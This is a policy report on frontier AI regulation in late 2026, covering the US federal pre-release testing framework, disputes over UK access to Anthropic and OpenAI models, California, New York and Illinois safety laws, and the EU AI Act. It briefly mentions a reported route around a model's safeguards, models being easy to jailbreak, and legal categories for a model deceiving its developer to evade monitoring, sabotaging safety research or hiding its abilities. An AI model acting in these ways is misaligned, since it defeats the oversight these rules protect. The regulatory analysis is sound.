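This access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and leaks by insiders. These conditions matter because, according to the Congressional Research Service, federal systems holding sensitive information about many models could attract attackers. The service also expects participating companies to face closer questioning about their training data, model design and test results.

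The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get early access. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Under a separate clause, agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

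The clause ruling out compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits restricts only what officials can do under the same section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under existing law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order does not set out what should happen if the tests find a serious danger. The government can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but if the developer refuses, officials have to look for legal authority outside the order to delay the release.

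### The weeks before the framework

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government said it was concerned about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without bypassing safeguards. It also said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and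 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. The company accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create that power by law, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

Four days before lifting the ban, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" on the risks.

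The episode explains a claim that later appeared in coverage of the British dispute, that Washington had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The claim is broadly right, but the directive cut off models that were already in use, and it lasted 18 days.

The US restrictions on Mythos also affected foreign governments' testers while they lasted. Delegates at a meeting of AI safety institutes in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before similar actions, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

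In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told CNN's Hadas Gold that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

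*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, an article reposted by the University of Georgia, recounts how company executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. OpenAI could legally refuse the request. But the government had just shut a competitor out of its foreign markets, so OpenAI was under more pressure to comply than the word "voluntary" suggests.

CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists for their early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes CNBC's report to two people familiar with the matter. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official who disputed the report and said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

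### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official confirmed without describing the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

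Most of what outsiders know comes from a meeting with technology companies on 4 August. People familiar with the discussion said that the government would review only closed models, according to Giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. This excludes the open-weight models that companies such as Meta and Nvidia develop. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, which makes reviewing them beforehand more useful than reviewing closed ones.

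In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown the document to selected companies and had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this selective sharing helps the largest companies, which know what the government will look for while their competitors have to guess.

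Democrats were still pressing the White House about its secret AI framework in October (Ashley Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). There was no sign by early December that the administration had published the framework.

At least two companies have used the process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive". Google worked with the government on Gemini 4 Argon, which it gave first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. These cases show that large developers are willing to take part, but it is hard to judge from them how thorough the reviews are, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

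### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Glasswing. AISI had not received it for testing beforehand, although comparable US organisations had. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The model had relaxed safeguards, so a testing institute would particularly want to examine it.

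Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials feared American developers were becoming more protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said Anthropic had been clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Britain had therefore lost its special position, but Anthropic had not singled it out.

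A broader restriction emerged three weeks later. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy may also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor the administration has confirmed a connection.

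A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Bloomberg's story in Business Standard, the US government wanted to be sure that US-made models were secure before companies shared them with partners, including the UK. The British government played down the effect and said that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The request concerned only the order of testing, but a delay before release can have much the same effect as permanently excluding AISI. If US agencies finish shortly before the launch, AISI has no time to find a weakness and have the developer fix it. AISI can still test the public version like any other customer, but not a version with reduced safeguards.

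On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He said that Britain had spent several weeks working with the US government and developers to "retain access" before release. The only model the announcement named was Google's, and Google had not been part of the reported request. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express.

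Better evidence that access had returned for at least one of the two companies came in November, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last. When asked about it, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Criticisms and the government's reasons

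The administration generally defends a voluntary system by arguing that heavy regulation would slow American companies and weaken the country's lead over China. Companies that cooperate get a quick review, and the government gets a chance to prepare its defences. Critics mostly complain about who controls the testing and how little anyone else can see of it, though few object to the testing itself.

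The benchmark is classified for good reason, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to score below the threshold, and the tasks might reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. But the White House could publish the rest of the framework, including how a company applies, how long a review takes and what follows a bad result, without revealing any test questions. It did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News.

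The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The order requires consultation only with other parts of the same administration, so no outside expert is in a position to notice a mistake. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, since an agency that wants to use a capability is not the ideal judge of whether others should have it. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

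The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The independent assessment would take more money and more time, which is scarce in a review of at most 30 days.

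Early access to a strong model is valuable, and the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive it. Officials could therefore favour companies they like or punish a developer that has crossed them. This concern is more than theoretical, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 and the two were in court over it. But the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests that it was worried about cyber capability and not only about Anthropic. There is no public evidence that officials chose any partner as a political favour, but such favouritism would be hard to detect without published criteria. The federation wants NIST to write and publish them.

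The order focuses on cyberattacks because Mythos had just shown what models could do in that area, and because early access lets defenders fix specific weaknesses. Defenders cannot patch a pathogen in the same way, but the government could still use a warning about biological risk to press for better safeguards. The designation process does not cover that risk. CAISI's separate agreements partly make up for this, since its staff have tested models for biological capabilities.

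The administration has turned to the companies to address these wider risks. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised outside audits and internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that Trump called this "self-policing". The companies will choose and pay the auditors. On 3 December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

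## State disclosure laws in the United States

Companies can withdraw from the federal testing agreements, but three states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and parts of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws require developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. They apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, which in practice means nearly every major developer in the world, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

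SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. In a message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom wrote at the time that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then asked a group of experts to design one. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. By September 2025 the committee was describing the bill as "very light-touch".

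### Who must comply in California

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started a training run meant to pass that figure, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A company can therefore come under the law months before it has a model to release. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

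A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The state cannot fine it under the Act for neglecting these duties, because the penalties apply only to large developers. The start-up also does not have to publish a safety framework. If a company with billions in revenue owned it, all the duties and penalties would apply.

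When California passed the law, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie warned that the threshold missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

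### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of models, including the danger that a model evades human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

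Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can include all this in system cards, which most of them already published.

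A release in this sense can come before the public launch. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless that party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. A company that lets selected banks use a new model to repair their software would probably have to provide the report at that point.

California does not require developers to publish transparency reports for models they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if the developer tells the office in writing. A company that rarely assesses its internal models will therefore have little to send.

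### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

These duties centre on catastrophic risk, which covers three dangers under the law: help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and loss of control. The risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It can arise from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, so the definition also covers models that the company has never released.

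Under the definition, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so lawful cyber operations by the National Security Agency would not count. Because the harm must come from one incident, a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would fall outside the definition even though they total $2 billion.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

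- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

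In SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, only the clause on deception can produce a warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to give the state early information. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, in which property damage from a theft is enough.

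A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. A company could argue that the 15 days begin when its investigators confirm what happened, not when an engineer first notices something odd.

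The office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. SB 53 gives it no power to order a test or delay a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amended final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought several definitions into line with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the deadline as one of the most disputed points in the negotiations. The short deadline gets information to officials sooner, but an early report may have to leave out the incident's cause.

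New York also created an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services and gave it the power to make rules, so it can add detail to the duties without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly cannot do this. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue, so only the state's attorney general can bring a case, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

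Illinois went further with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Developers will publish a redacted summary of the audit and give the full version to the state, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use will go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general will also receive the incident reports, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

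Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and certain other duties begin on 1 January 2028. The National Law Review puts most of the main duties in 2028, including transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets most of the law as applying from 2027, with the framework and audits following later.

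Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, which prevents its cities from making their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
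| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Partly 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
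| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Source | GovBuddy | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, eWEEK, IRMI | National Law Review, Latham & Watkins |

### SB 53's first year

Safety frameworks are now legally binding under California's SB 53, but the Legislature noted in the bill that the major developers had already been publishing them voluntarily. The existence of these frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the law changed what companies do.

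There is better evidence that the state laws are shaping how companies organise their compliance. OpenAI had raised concerns about SB 53 but endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the Illinois House passed that bill unanimously, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. According to Mondaq, OpenAI said the states were beginning to create a "de facto national framework". OpenAI may have supported the bill partly because one set of rules across three large states is cheaper to follow than three sets.

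In February 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) still had not released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime. It has since opened a secure portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. The Cal OES page describing the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not include a count of the reports received, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Until the office begins publishing anonymised annual totals, which it must do from 1 January 2027, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

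In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating triggered extra protection against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cyber rating alone did not require the extra safeguards. But it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

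The state would have to sue to obtain a penalty, and it is unclear whether Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has investigated the complaint. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building the office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The cases he discussed involved chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or gave them instructions about suicide, and sexualised images made by xAI's Grok. He may well prioritise those harms over catastrophic risks that have not yet materialised.

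Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In the Carnegie study of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still treated several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call the law a critical first step but want California to build its evaluation capacity, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which needs people who can read incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-author, has moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates.

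### Holding developers to their own rules

The main objection to SB 53 is that a developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. The law lists topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom's office promised in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), that the law would support innovation and protect public safety, but Newsom also said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

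Defenders reply that nobody yet knows what the right detailed rules would be. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure gives lawmakers the information to write better rules later, based on demonstrated risks. Defenders can also point out that a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

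How much this helps depends on what each company's framework contains. Suppose one company promises that two outside teams will test every model for biological risk before release, and another promises "appropriate outside testing". If both release a model without any outside testing, the first has clearly broken the law, while the second could argue that none was appropriate. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's defence depended on the meaning of a sentence it had written itself.

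A developer can also change its rules, and SB 53 does not require advance notice. A company could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the change by the end of the month. It would have to explain the change, and its transparency report for the new model would have to summarise what it had done to follow its framework. Outsiders could therefore learn of the change, but only after the release.

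False statements are hard to prosecute because the law excuses any that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The fine is also small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations could add up to more, and a court finding that a company had misled the public about safety could drive customers away. But fines alone are unlikely to deter a company from an important release.

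The legal duty to follow the framework works well against outright lies and clear broken promises, provided someone finds out about them. It does little about a framework that was weak from the start. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify", but so far California law relies much more on trust than on verification.

The Illinois audits will supply some of that verification. An auditor may find a skipped test that no journalist or employee has reported. But auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with weak rules could still pass. The developer also hires the auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client when there are few others. New York's new office could raise the standard companies must meet if it chooses to write demanding rules.

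### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report problems because officials cannot routinely inspect developers. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem.

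The law makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order temporary protection early in the case, and it stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform directors and officers every quarter, except any who are accused.

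Critics object mainly that California's whistleblower protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer on a product team who happens to discover a dangerous capability may not qualify. The definition does not mention contractors, and the list of protected recipients leaves out journalists.

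California's general whistleblower law protects employees on any team who report a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. If a company breaks its own framework, an engineer can report it to the authorities. But that protection depends on a suspected breach of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that the framework never addressed, and that breaks no other law, has much less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

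### Federal attempts to override state laws

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 a group of senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws (Babwah Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too.

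An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override (preempt) it. New York completed the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted SB 315 after Trump signed the order. The order may have had more effect in other states. Babwah Brennen counts 29 states that passed AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 39 by the same point in 2025, although the total number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. The decline does not follow a simple pattern by party or by the broadband money at stake, so it is hard to say how much of it the order caused.

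The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft on 4 June 2026. It would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Much of the existing state legislation would remain in force.

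The dispute is partly about how strict a national standard should be. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good one. Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, because a federal copy would extend SB 53's lack of verification to the whole country. If Congress adopted California's duties and barred states from adding to them, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and foreign governments agree on the broad outline of frontier rules but differ on definitions and scope, and such differences have delayed legislation before.

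SB 53 already allows for a federal standard. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also break California law.

On 2 December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the federal government was still relying on executive powers written for other purposes, while ideas such as compulsory testing before release remained proposals. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

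## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives regulators powers over frontier models that no US state has. The European Commission's AI Office can test a model itself, order its developer to reduce a risk and have the model taken off the EU market. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. These developers must all document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, which address catastrophic harm.

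### How a model gets systemic-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives a model this status if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

The provision reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. A company that committed on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, probably months before it had a finished model to test.

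A developer can contest the classification, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Evidence that training was unusually inefficient would presumably help only if the inefficiency left the model weak.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in *Annex XIII* (Mishcon de Reya) include the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can therefore designate a distilled model that performs like a much larger one, but only if someone notices the model.

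The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It was still 10^25 in the text in force on 27 July 2026.

### The four duties

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
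- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. Most developers look for those details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

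### The Code of Practice step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a safety framework. In it, the developer describes how it will assess and limit systemic risk, when it will test a model during development, who is responsible, and what levels of risk it will accept. The developer gives the AI Office the full framework.

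The developer then applies the framework to each model. It must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, a signatory has promised not to proceed until it has reduced the risk. But the developer decides what is acceptable by its own criteria, much as it does under California's SB 53.

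The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks, safeguards, model's behaviour and any outside evaluations. The developer must update it as the risks change. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model before any official has read the report.

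Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

For serious incidents, the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

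- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* highlights the first two deadlines, which are most relevant to a model that breaks into other systems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason for companies to stay silent. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that it is less clear how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

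Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta signed none of the Code. The chapters xAI rejected deal with transparency and copyright, so Meta is the main American holdout on catastrophic risk.

### What the AI Office can order

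The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission. It held these with developers for a year before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it continues to use them. If talking is not enough, it can now:

1. demand documents and information;
2. demand access to a model and evaluate it;
3. require the developer to reduce a risk;
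4. have the developer restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

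The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Employees and contractors can contact the AI Office themselves through an anonymous online inbox.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel. Ordinary users do not, because the public complaints tool excludes the duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

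### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, under pressure from business groups to pause the AI Act, the Commission proposed amendments to it, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation took effect three days later, less than a week before the AI Office's new powers did.

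The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the start of enforcement. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments to the articles on systemic-risk status and fines, and *Article 55*, on the legal reference site euaiact.com, confirms that the four duties have not changed since the Act was adopted. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a date the Commission gave before the Omnibus passed.

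The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model, for example, now comes under the Office, whereas before it might have come under a national authority. The Office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

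### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

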